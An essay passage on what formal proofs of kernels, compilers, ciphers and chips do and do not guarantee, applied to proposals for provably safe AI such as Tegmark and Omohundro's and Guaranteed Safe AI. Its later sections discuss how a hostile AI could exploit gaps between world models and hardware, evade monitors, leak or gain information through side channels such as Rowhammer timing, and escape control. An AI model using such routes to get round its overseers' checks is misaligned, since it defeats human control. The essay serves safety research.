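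The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users to report problems. But they had searched the verified systems specifically for protocol bugs, so the proofs probably did prevent such bugs.

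They attribute this to redundancy. A bug in a verified component survives only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this kind, the compiler tests by Yang and colleagues, which found 11 bugs in CompCert. Kobeissi's 2026 count for Cryspen's libraries shows a similar pattern, with most of the vulnerabilities in unverified code. A broader study, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), surveyed verified systems in use to find out how much verification helps practical software development.

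### Do errors gather at the verification boundary?

Most of the errors found in verified software were close to the boundary between verified and unverified code. This could be because people searched there more, since there seems little point in searching code that has a proof.

Three searches suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Fonseca and colleagues looked hard for protocol bugs and found none, and Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified optimiser. Claude did not know which parts of lean-zip had proofs, but both bugs it found were in unverified code. Lean's own safety checks explain part of that result. Together, the three searches are good evidence that verified code contains fewer errors than the code around it.

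It is less clear that the boundary is more prone to failure than the rest of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their study, so they could not have found errors clustering there. Spectre and Rowhammer exploit hardware, far from any boundary in the code.

There are still good reasons to expect trouble at the boundary. Each of the three teams had written its own shim layer, which few people had ever used, whereas millions of people use an operating system every day. The two sides of a boundary can also each be reasonable but incompatible. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and its shim layer had no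 known bugs.

The boundary is also small, typically a few hundred lines, which makes it practical to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the shim layer, the specification and the tools, which together detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One test deliberately breaks the program and checks that verification fails. Another checks that the verifier rejects a false statement.

### Who benefits from a list of assumptions?

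Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, wrote of its assumptions in 2009: "To attack any of these properties, this is where you would have to look." Murray and van Oorschot quote him and count this as a benefit of proofs, because reviewers can concentrate on the same places.

seL4's developers have used their own list in this way. The researchers who proved the kernel's confidentiality in 2012 warned that a program might still pass information through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads and so forgets to clear. Within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel, on the very processor type for which they had verified seL4. The processor keeps a record of which memory location a program has reserved for an update, and the kernel did not clear this record when it switched between programs. The team then used a detailed model of the ARM instruction set to prove whether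 other channels of this kind existed. Even so, the developers had to fix a similar leak through another register in 2026.

Keeping assumptions unpublished does not seem to protect anyone. Researchers found the ones that failed in SSH in 2009 and in the masked chips, even though nobody had published them.

A list of known flaws is much more dangerous than a list of assumptions. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a company's record of confirmed but unfixed vulnerabilities is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because somebody has already done the searching. An assumption can become a known flaw once it has failed somewhere. seL4's release notes disclosed one cache crash two years before the developers fixed a related one, so anyone who read the notes in between had a good idea where to look.

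Developers can also publish exactly what they have proved. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose automatic checks record, for every function, whether a proof exists and whether it succeeded. Of 33,955 functions, 11,970 passed an automatically generated check for certain memory errors and other undefined behaviour. Only 989 have a proof against a formal contract, which states what the function requires and what it guarantees. The main tool does not check for some other faults, such as two threads changing the same data at once. Attackers can see from the published record that nearly two thirds of the functions have no proof, but the code is already public, and volunteers need the record to decide what to prove next.

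### Proofs that change the system

Proofs can affect the system they are about. Murray and van Oorschot call these effects side effects and distinguish changes to the code from restrictions on how people may use it. They compare two sets:

- **P:** the changes and restrictions needed to make a proof work
- **A:** the changes and restrictions needed to stop real attacks

Ideally P and A would be identical, and Murray and van Oorschot suspect most researchers imagine they are. In practice, some of P may only make the system slower or less useful, and the proof may omit some of A. A change in P can even create a vulnerability. To prove that programs on seL4 cannot communicate through stored data, researchers introduced a new scheduler, which might allow programs to communicate through timing.

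seL4's confidentiality theorem also requires users to switch off the mechanism that passes interrupts from devices to programs. Drivers then have to keep asking their devices whether anything has happened. This makes sense if interrupts could leak secrets, but some users only need the kernel to keep programs' memory apart. A weaker theorem for them may be within reach, but when Murray and van Oorschot wrote in 2018, nobody had proved one. Users who left interrupts on therefore got no assurance from the theorem even about memory.

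Counter mode, one of the changes that Bellare and colleagues made to SSH for their proofs, also stopped the 2009 attack, but their use of random starting values did not. Useful restrictions can have drawbacks. IronFleet's developers proved that every message fits into a single network packet, which rules out a kind of crash that occurred in Verdi, but they did so by limiting how much data the system can hold.

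The 2024 repair to Sancus made the theorem true again, but the enclave still leaks as much as before.

Murray and van Oorschot know of no way to measure how far P and A overlap. They point out that P's drawbacks affect users whether or not the proof's assumptions hold on their machines.

### Can a proof say anything about a physical machine?

In the 1980s two philosophers argued that such gaps are unavoidable. Smith had the moon and the missile-warning system in mind, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

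1. Programmers base a program on a model of the part of the world it deals with.
2. Every model leaves things out, because a complete one would be too complex to use.
3. The running program acts on the real world, including whatever the model leaves out.
4. A proof of correctness relates the program to the model, and nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world.
5. A proof therefore cannot guarantee that the program will do what people want.

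Smith's everyday example is a traffic light that detects cars by their metal. Bicycles contain too little iron to trigger it, and Smith once saw the lights change while a slow tractor was still halfway across the junction. Smith also doubted that verification could scale beyond programs of a few hundred lines. seL4 and CompCert have since shown that it can, but their size does not affect the five steps.

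James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), an article in Communications of the ACM that provoked dozens of angry and approving letters. As critics summarised it, with Fetzer's qualified approval, the argument was:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which are abstract, but not for programs that a machine can execute. A running program is a physical process, and we can never know physical processes with mathematical certainty.
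3. Trying to provide guarantees that are impossible achieves little and may do a lot of harm.

Verification researchers attacked all three points. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young rejected the first, saying that they wanted highly accurate predictions, not certainty. Some of their colleagues had promised more. William Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, as expecting confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics" once the program, compiler and hardware all had proofs. But Hoare also wrote in 1986 that real computers and programs were nothing like this mathematical ideal. The mathematician Richard Dudley accused participants in the debate of leaving that passage out.

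In *Fetzer*, Peter Ladkin (2019) offers a counterexample to the second point. If a specification is true whatever happens, a single logical step proves that any real program meets it. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but such a specification is useless. Popek's formula for a secure kernel had this defect. Proving something useful still requires a model of the machine.

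The logician Jon Barwise gave a better answer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which compares verification to other applied mathematics. Nobody can prove that a bridge or a planet will behave as its equations predict, but we have good evidence that the equations fit. Barwise blames much of the dispute on the "Fallacy of Identification", mistaking a model for the thing it describes. He thinks models of computers are better than most because people built computers and understand them. Models of a computer's users and surroundings are much harder to get right.

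McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, proposed separate specifications for what a program outputs and for what its outputs achieve. Mathematics can settle whether a program that directs aircraft to land clears a second plane only after receiving a signal that the first has left the runway, because that depends only on the program. Whether the planes land safely also depends on sensors, radios and pilots, so one can prove it only within a theory of how they behave.

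Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. The two sides therefore agreed on more than their tone suggested. They still disagreed on his third point, whether the gap between model and machine makes verification pointless.

On this point the records of seL4 and CompCert count against Fetzer. Proofs about models have clearly made physical machines more reliable.

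But security is a harder test than the one Barwise had in mind, because he required a model to fit "in normal circumstances" and attackers create abnormal ones. They shine a laser into a photon detector, for example, or open the same row of memory hundreds of thousands of times in a fraction of a second. Hoare's condition is not enough either, because the electronics in the Spectre attack worked as their designers intended.

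Bevier and his co-authors argued that the difference between a physical AND gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. The difference rarely affects the gate's final output, which is what correctness proofs rely on. In the masked chips, however, gates briefly switched when they should not have, and this revealed the key even though every result was right. So a model of a gate can be accurate enough to prove that a chip computes correctly but not that it keeps its key secret.

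### Differences that matter

If users know an assumption, they can sometimes enforce it. Someone who reads that seL4's proofs exclude memory access by devices can buy hardware that restricts such access. Murray and van Oorschot separate such conditions, which users control, from assumptions about how hardware behaves and what attackers can do. They see a moral hazard in assumptions about attackers, because a researcher can make a difficult proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. But knowing an assumption helps little if nobody can check it. SIKE's designers stated their assumption clearly, and it looked sound until somebody refuted it.

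Failures also differ in whether a repair can be permanent. A corrected proof or specification stays correct unless somebody changes the system. Repairs against physical effects often last only until someone finds the next effect, as happened with Rowhammer. The repairs that lasted either removed an assumption, as measurement-device-independent protocols did, or covered a whole class of attacks, as Granite's theorem did. Sistany credits Chlipala with the point that a proof permanently eliminates a category of bug, while finding and fixing bugs removes them one at a time.

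The consequences for users vary most of all. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found made servers crash or hang. This is serious for systems that must stay available, but operators usually notice a crash and can restart the machine. One of the nine also let a client inject extra commands into a request. The escape from a virtual machine on seL4 would have given an attacker control of the whole computer. Leaks of secret keys are harder to notice than a crash or an escape, since the system continues to work normally. The victims of a blinding attack would see an error rate of zero. An attacker with a stolen SGX attestation key can deceive even people who have never used the machine it came from.

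Where a failure occurs is a poor guide to how severe it is. Gaps in models caused both the seL4 crash, which an extra check prevents, and the theft of SGX keys. A team choosing which assumptions to test first should therefore also ask what an attacker would gain if each one failed.

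## What the cases imply for guarantees of AI safety

Some researchers want to guarantee the safety of advanced AI with the kinds of proof used for ciphers, kernels and compilers. The attacker would be the AI itself or someone using it, and might search for gaps between the proof's model and reality far more thoroughly than the people who attacked SSH or SGX did.

### Proof as the only safe path

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest proposal. They would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms but generally not deploy those networks, because their inner workings seem too messy to verify. Other AI tools would rewrite what a network has learned as proof-carrying code, which is ordinary software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Global standards would require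 powerful processors to run only such code.

Tegmark (2023) gave a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Tegmark and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and a program automatically extracted its method as Python code. They proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. Few tasks that people give to AI have a specification as short and undisputed as that of addition.

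The argument for relying on proof runs as follows:

1. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
2. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it.
3. People can build hardware that runs only programs with proofs of safety.
4. Running such programs on such hardware is therefore the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

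### Impossible in the model

No AI can prove a false statement or find a counterexample to a true one. But a theorem only rules out events in a model, so an attacker can still succeed where the real system differs from the model. In the blinding attack on quantum key distribution, the eavesdropper gets the whole key without breaking the quantum-mechanical rule against copying photons.

In the talk, Tegmark asked for a stronger guarantee, that the laws of physics should make harm impossible. A theorem giving that guarantee could assume only physical law and a correct description of the equipment. Quantum key distribution is the closest existing attempt, and most of its assumptions still concern the equipment and the people who run it.

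Even simple specifications can miss what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The 2009 attack on SSH could recover part of a password, and an attacker who obtained the rest could log in with valid credentials. The specification would still hold while a stranger used the computer. People want only authorised users to get in, but a computer cannot directly observe whether a user is authorised. It has to infer this from a password, a key or a fingerprint.

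### What Gödel's theorem guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro use Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a safety property with no proof can be violated. The theorem applies to axioms in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. If a statement cannot be proved from the axioms, it is false in at least one mathematical structure that satisfies them.

That structure need not be the real device. Suppose the axioms for a lock describe its pins but don't settle whether a pin clicks when someone pushes it to the right height. The claim "Nobody can pick this lock by listening" then has no proof, because the axioms also fit locks that click. The real lock may still be silent, so the missing proof shows only that the description is too vague to settle the question.

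Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. This helps because a checker with a complete list of the states and the steps between them can in principle explore everything the machine can reach, and either find a violation or prove that there is none. The designers of VRASED did this for its small hardware module. But a device with four kilobytes of memory has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states, so a failed search for a proof may only mean that the proof is hard to find. A list of digital states also leaves out physical effects, such as the waiting times that attackers used against VRASED.

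To matter, a violation has to be practical as well as possible. No one can prove that an attacker will never read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, because the attacker might guess the key. But an attacker who made a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in 800 million of succeeding. Cryptographers therefore prove limits on an attacker's chances, not that an attack is impossible.

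The devices that Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts check a formal rule before they let a drone fly or a laboratory machine start. Some of these checks would rely on digital signatures, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge any digital signature. The devices would therefore also depend on a hardness assumption, as SIKE did.

Without a proof, nobody can rule out that a practical attack on a system exists. This is weaker than the claim that every system without a proof has a usable flaw, which the completeness theorem does not show, but it may be enough to justify much of the work.

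### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their hardware's guarantee to a law of nature, in that the hardware could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. They name Intel's SGX and Apple's Secure Enclave as similar existing facilities, although the Foreshadow attack had extracted SGX's attestation key five years earlier. They do not call SGX sufficient, and they write that security against a hostile AGI needs hardware with precise models and proofs, which SGX lacks.

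The hardware would have to stay correct after it has checked a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could save time by remembering which programs have passed and checking each only once. If a Rowhammer attack then flipped a bit of the program in memory, the record would still show a valid proof, but the processor would run a different program. The guarantee therefore also depends on the memory chips and their error correction.

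A chip can also contain parts that its logic design does not show. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a malicious design in which a rarely used instruction charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a backdoor. A proof about the logic would not reveal the capacitor. They propose protected manufacturing and chips that are easier to inspect.

For finished devices, Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys, with a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. The cases suggest how demanding this is. The WireTap attackers read an SGX machine's memory traffic without changing it, and in a quantum system a laser burned out the sensor that should have raised the alarm. Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that an attacker could disable a device by triggering the erasure of its keys.

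They list the central difficulty among their open problems. Any physical system can be approximated as a computation, they write, so a key challenge is to bound the approximation errors and work out how they affect the system's behaviour. The comparison with a law of nature holds only if somebody solves this problem. Until then, hardware that cannot run an unproved program is a research goal, and arguments for AI safety cannot assume it exists.

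### A guarantee relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a weaker claim, and Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A system is guaranteed safe in their sense if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts. Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Task | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
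| World model | Predict how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A description that somebody has proved faithful to the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Define which effects are acceptable | Ordinary language that another AI interprets | Formal rules that cover every important kind of harm |
| Verifier | Check the AI or its output | A set of tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm |

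For a self-driving car, the world model would describe other road users, the weather and the car's own components. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, with avoiding collisions, for example, ranked above keeping to a lane. The verifier would show that the driving system obeys the rules in every situation the world model allows, or breaks them with at most a stated probability.

This guarantee has the same conditional form as a proof about SSH or seL4. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever has happened before. The model is then right throughout, and the guarantee holds, with probability at least

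(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small changes in ε matter a great deal:

| ε | A million steps | A billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

A system that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days, and a thousand copies of it take a billion. The formula is conservative, because a mistaken world model does not always lead to harm.

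Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. With an ε of 10⁻⁶, a period of 10,000 steps is safe with probability 0.99. Over a hundred such periods, or a million steps, the probability falls to 0.37. Short periods therefore help only if engineers use the breaks to find and correct errors in the model.

### Can anyone bound ε against an attacker?

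An engineer could try to estimate ε by watching the system. After three billion independent steps without an error, they could be 95% confident that ε is at most 10⁻⁹, since a larger ε would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. At one step a second this takes 95 years, though running many copies in parallel could shorten it.

The estimate is valid only if later steps resemble the ones observed. Bentley's binary search worked for years, but anyone able to supply a long enough list could have made it fail at will, so for that attacker ε was close to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same objection to safety testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. The objection applies equally to a world model validated by testing.

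In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's blog post *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro separates chance events that an adversary cannot influence, for which ordinary statistics are enough, from events that only look random. For example, mechanical engineers have good models of steel beams, but an adversary who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. Omohundro concludes that formal models must also include the ways their own assumptions could fail.

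A cryptographic security proof can bound the advantage of every efficient attacker at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but only for attackers with the abilities that the model gives them. The ε in the formula has to cover abilities that nobody has thought of, and no proof inside the model can limit how likely those are.

A model cannot be wrong about behaviour it does not restrict, so one way to avoid estimating ε for part of a system is to let the model allow any behaviour there. Measurement-device-independent protocols let the detectors behave in any way, and seL4's proof lets ordinary programs do anything with the memory they can access. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. The world model would list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check them all.

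However, the results can become too vague to use. Omohundro illustrates this with the expression x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. A simple method that tracks only the range of each number gives a result between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. In a large neural network, such errors build up over billions of operations, and another participant in the discussion argued that the final range would contain no information.

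Omohundro answered that the large network could produce a smaller program or control policy, with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, so nobody would have to verify the network itself. The other participant thought that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would make the systems hopelessly uncompetitive.

If a model of human behaviour allows any response to advice, including violence, then no advice can be proved safe. A useful proof must therefore assume that people won't respond in certain ways, and that assumption could be false.

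### What the critics doubt

Critics of these proposals first distinguish a program from its effects. NASA engineers used formal tools to check part of the digital design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Similarly, no drone today comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone.

Biology is even harder to model. Proving by simulation that a new virus is harmless would require a model of the human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with two billion atoms; a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

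Supporters answer that a model can be correct without being exact. To prove that a machine never overheats, it is enough to show that its temperature stays below a limit, without knowing the exact temperature. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list. Nobody can formalise whether a sequence is harmful, but a small program can check whether it is on the list. The people who compile the list still have to judge what is harmful, and the actual machine still has to match the description used in the proof.

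A buyer cannot easily check that last condition. The factory may have built a different circuit from the one the proof describes. Remote attestation would help, but only while the keys that sign the reports stay secret.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, supports work on the approach as part of a varied research programme but does not believe it guarantees safety. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls safety a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around it. He asks what world model and specification could prevent disasters in a biology laboratory without blocking legitimate research on dangerous organisms.

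Hatfield-Dodds also put money on the question. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 that no such lock would exist by the end of 2026. To win, his opponent, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, needs:

- a formally verified design with at least a thousand usable keys
- at least three working copies
- expert lockpickers who know the design and have failed to open the lock by the end of 2027.

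Months later the opponent put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

The lock is a good test because it is much simpler than an AI, yet a proof that it cannot be picked would still depend on what counts as picking. One reader asked about an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro proposed changing the design in response. In today's locks, the parts that sense the key also check it, so a lockpicker can feel which pins are right. If the lock sensed the key in one place and checked it in another that the lockpicker could not reach, no tool in the keyhole could reveal the correct pattern. This resembles the repairs that worked best in cryptography, which removed a channel instead of trying to list the attacks on it.

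Another sceptic in the same discussion, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that researchers there needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the ones AI safety requires. The history of SSH supports this, because cryptographers kept improving their definitions and their model still did not cover the Terrapin attack.

### Do stated assumptions make a method safer?

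The most general reply to the critics is that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that if nobody can build a world model good enough to guarantee some property, presumably nobody can guarantee it by any other method.

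Writing down assumptions is useful, as seL4's published assumptions show, but people can write down only the assumptions they know they are making. An explicit world model would not have helped the designers of the masked chips unless one of them had already thought of glitches.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI dangerous enough to take control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that the world must then be predictable enough for people to build good world models. But defenders have the harder task, because their model must be right about every plan the AI might choose, while the AI needs to predict the outcome of only one. An AI may also make good predictions in a form that no human can inspect.

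For hardware, Omohundro proposes including more physics in the model. A formal description of a memory chip's materials and electric fields could be used to identify every pattern of access that flips bits, and a verified tool could rewrite programs to avoid those patterns. This could work better than the manufacturers' protective circuits, which attackers have repeatedly evaded, because it would cover a whole class of attacks. It would still rely on measurements, because a limit on how many times a program may open a row between refreshes is safe only if it is low enough for the weakest row in every chip. Chips also become more vulnerable as their cells get smaller.

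### Proof as one layer of defence

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several layers of protection in addition to proofs, including a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with events and disables the AI if the two disagree. A self-driving car, for example, cannot safely switch off in traffic, so it would also need a simple backup controller to bring it to a safe stop.

Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. But if both depend on memory keeping its contents, one Rowhammer attack could defeat both. Murray and van Oorschot advise studying a proof's assumptions, which can help a designer choose a second safeguard that does not share them.

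Monitors can also miss serious attacks. The error check in quantum key distribution is a monitor, for example, and a blinding attack can leave it showing no errors. A monitor that measures only the quantities in the world model is likely to miss an effect that the model omits.

By 2025 some proponents had accordingly narrowed their aims. They recommended the approach mainly for fields with well-understood science, such as the management of electricity grids and supply chains, and thought it unsuitable for chatbots. Some verification specialists had given up on proving large neural networks correct and wanted instead to verify the software that an AI might attack and the interfaces through which a confined AI acts. Omohundro still held the stronger view in early 2025, arguing that any complex system without a proof is probably unsafe because powerful AI will find its flaws.

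### Keeping information out of a computation

An AI running on a real chip will leak information through timing, heat and power consumption. The blog post *Side-channels* argues that it is much easier to stop information from leaking into the AI. An AI that knows nothing about human psychology or virology would find it harder to manipulate people or design a pathogen.

The argument depends on determinism. If a program computes a fixed mathematical function correctly, its result depends only on its inputs. The temperature of the room, the time of day and the people outside cannot affect the result, so the program cannot learn about them. To achieve this, developers would deny the AI a clock, network access and random numbers, use error-correcting memory, and choose training data that reveal nothing about the subjects the AI must not learn about. An AI that learns Go only by playing against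 itself comes close to meeting these conditions.

Readers objected that rounding can reveal how a computer arranges its work. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010, so a program can detect the order in which the processors add. The AI can learn something about the computer this way, but hardly anything about people.

Spectre also lets a program read data it should not see, but according to the post, the attack needs a way to measure time. One reader suggested that a program could use Rowhammer as a clock by counting how many operations it takes to flip a bit.

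Another reader suggested that information could get in through hardware faults, such as bit errors caused by cosmic rays. The author replied that memory errors are too rare to matter. The quoted rates were 0.2 to 20 faults per billion hours of a device's running time. Training the language model GPT-3 took one to three million such hours, which gives at most 0.06 expected faults.

This calculation is sound for natural faults, but it does not address the suggestion about Rowhammer, where the faults are deliberate. Hardware that detects every flipped bit and halts would address it, because a program cannot learn anything once it has been halted.

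This is the most precise of the replies to the critics, because it removes a channel completely under conditions that engineers can test. But its scope is narrow. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including extensive discussion of psychology and virology, and an AI can still influence the world through the answers people read.

### How far the comparison with cryptography goes

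In one respect, the cases make the prospects for AI look better than they are, because people could fix the flaws after finding them. Theorists built a better model of SSH after the 2009 attack, and most of the vendors notified about Terrapin released patches within months. If an advanced AI escapes human control because of an error in a world model, developers may have no chance to release a corrected version. They can attack their own systems before deployment, but a flaw can go unnoticed for years, as the one in OCB2 did.

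AI also searches faster than the people who attacked the earlier systems. SIKE went unbroken for eleven years, although the attack that broke it used a theorem older than the scheme. AI systems have since refuted hypotheses that stood for decades and found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They may quickly find a gap that would have taken human attackers ten years to find.

Specifications are also harder to write for AI. "The attacker cannot tell which of two messages was encrypted" fits in a line and has a precise meaning. "The AI does not harm people" is imprecise, and defining it precisely would take more than a line. The relevant environment for a cipher is a communication channel and two devices, while for a general-purpose AI it includes everyone the AI deals with.

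Other differences favour the proponents. Proofs used to take so much work that engineers verified only small components. Verifying seL4 took a team years, whereas in 2026 AI agents proved security properties of compiled code from Signal's library. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted this kind of progress in 2023, when many people expected it to take decades. Engineers can now hope to verify compilers, drivers and processors that earlier projects had to trust, which would remove many of the failures near the verification boundary.

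Easier proofs have not yet made software secure. Goldhaber and Omohundro imagined that from 2025 an AI model for writing verified programs would spread widely and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear, but in 2026 AI agents were still finding dozens of unknown bugs in open hardware projects. People still have to decide what to prove and find out whether a description fits the physical device, and these tasks are now a bigger obstacle than writing the proofs. AI can help with specifications too, for example by finding cases where two candidate versions give different results.

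Engineering outside computing gives some encouragement. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving the bridges safe with certainty. But wind and water do not look for a bridge's weakest point, so the figures are better evidence about accidents than about a hostile AI.

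Proofs have a better record on correctness than on secrecy, as seL4 shows. Many of the physical attacks in the earlier cases stole secrets, and a system can leak a secret while computing every result correctly. A gatekeeper that only has to reject forbidden commands needs correct results more than secrecy. A small gatekeeper that compares commands with a fixed list is therefore a much more promising subject for a proof than the AI behind it. If it accepts new lists over a network, it also has to verify who sent them, and its safety then depends on somebody keeping the signing key secret.
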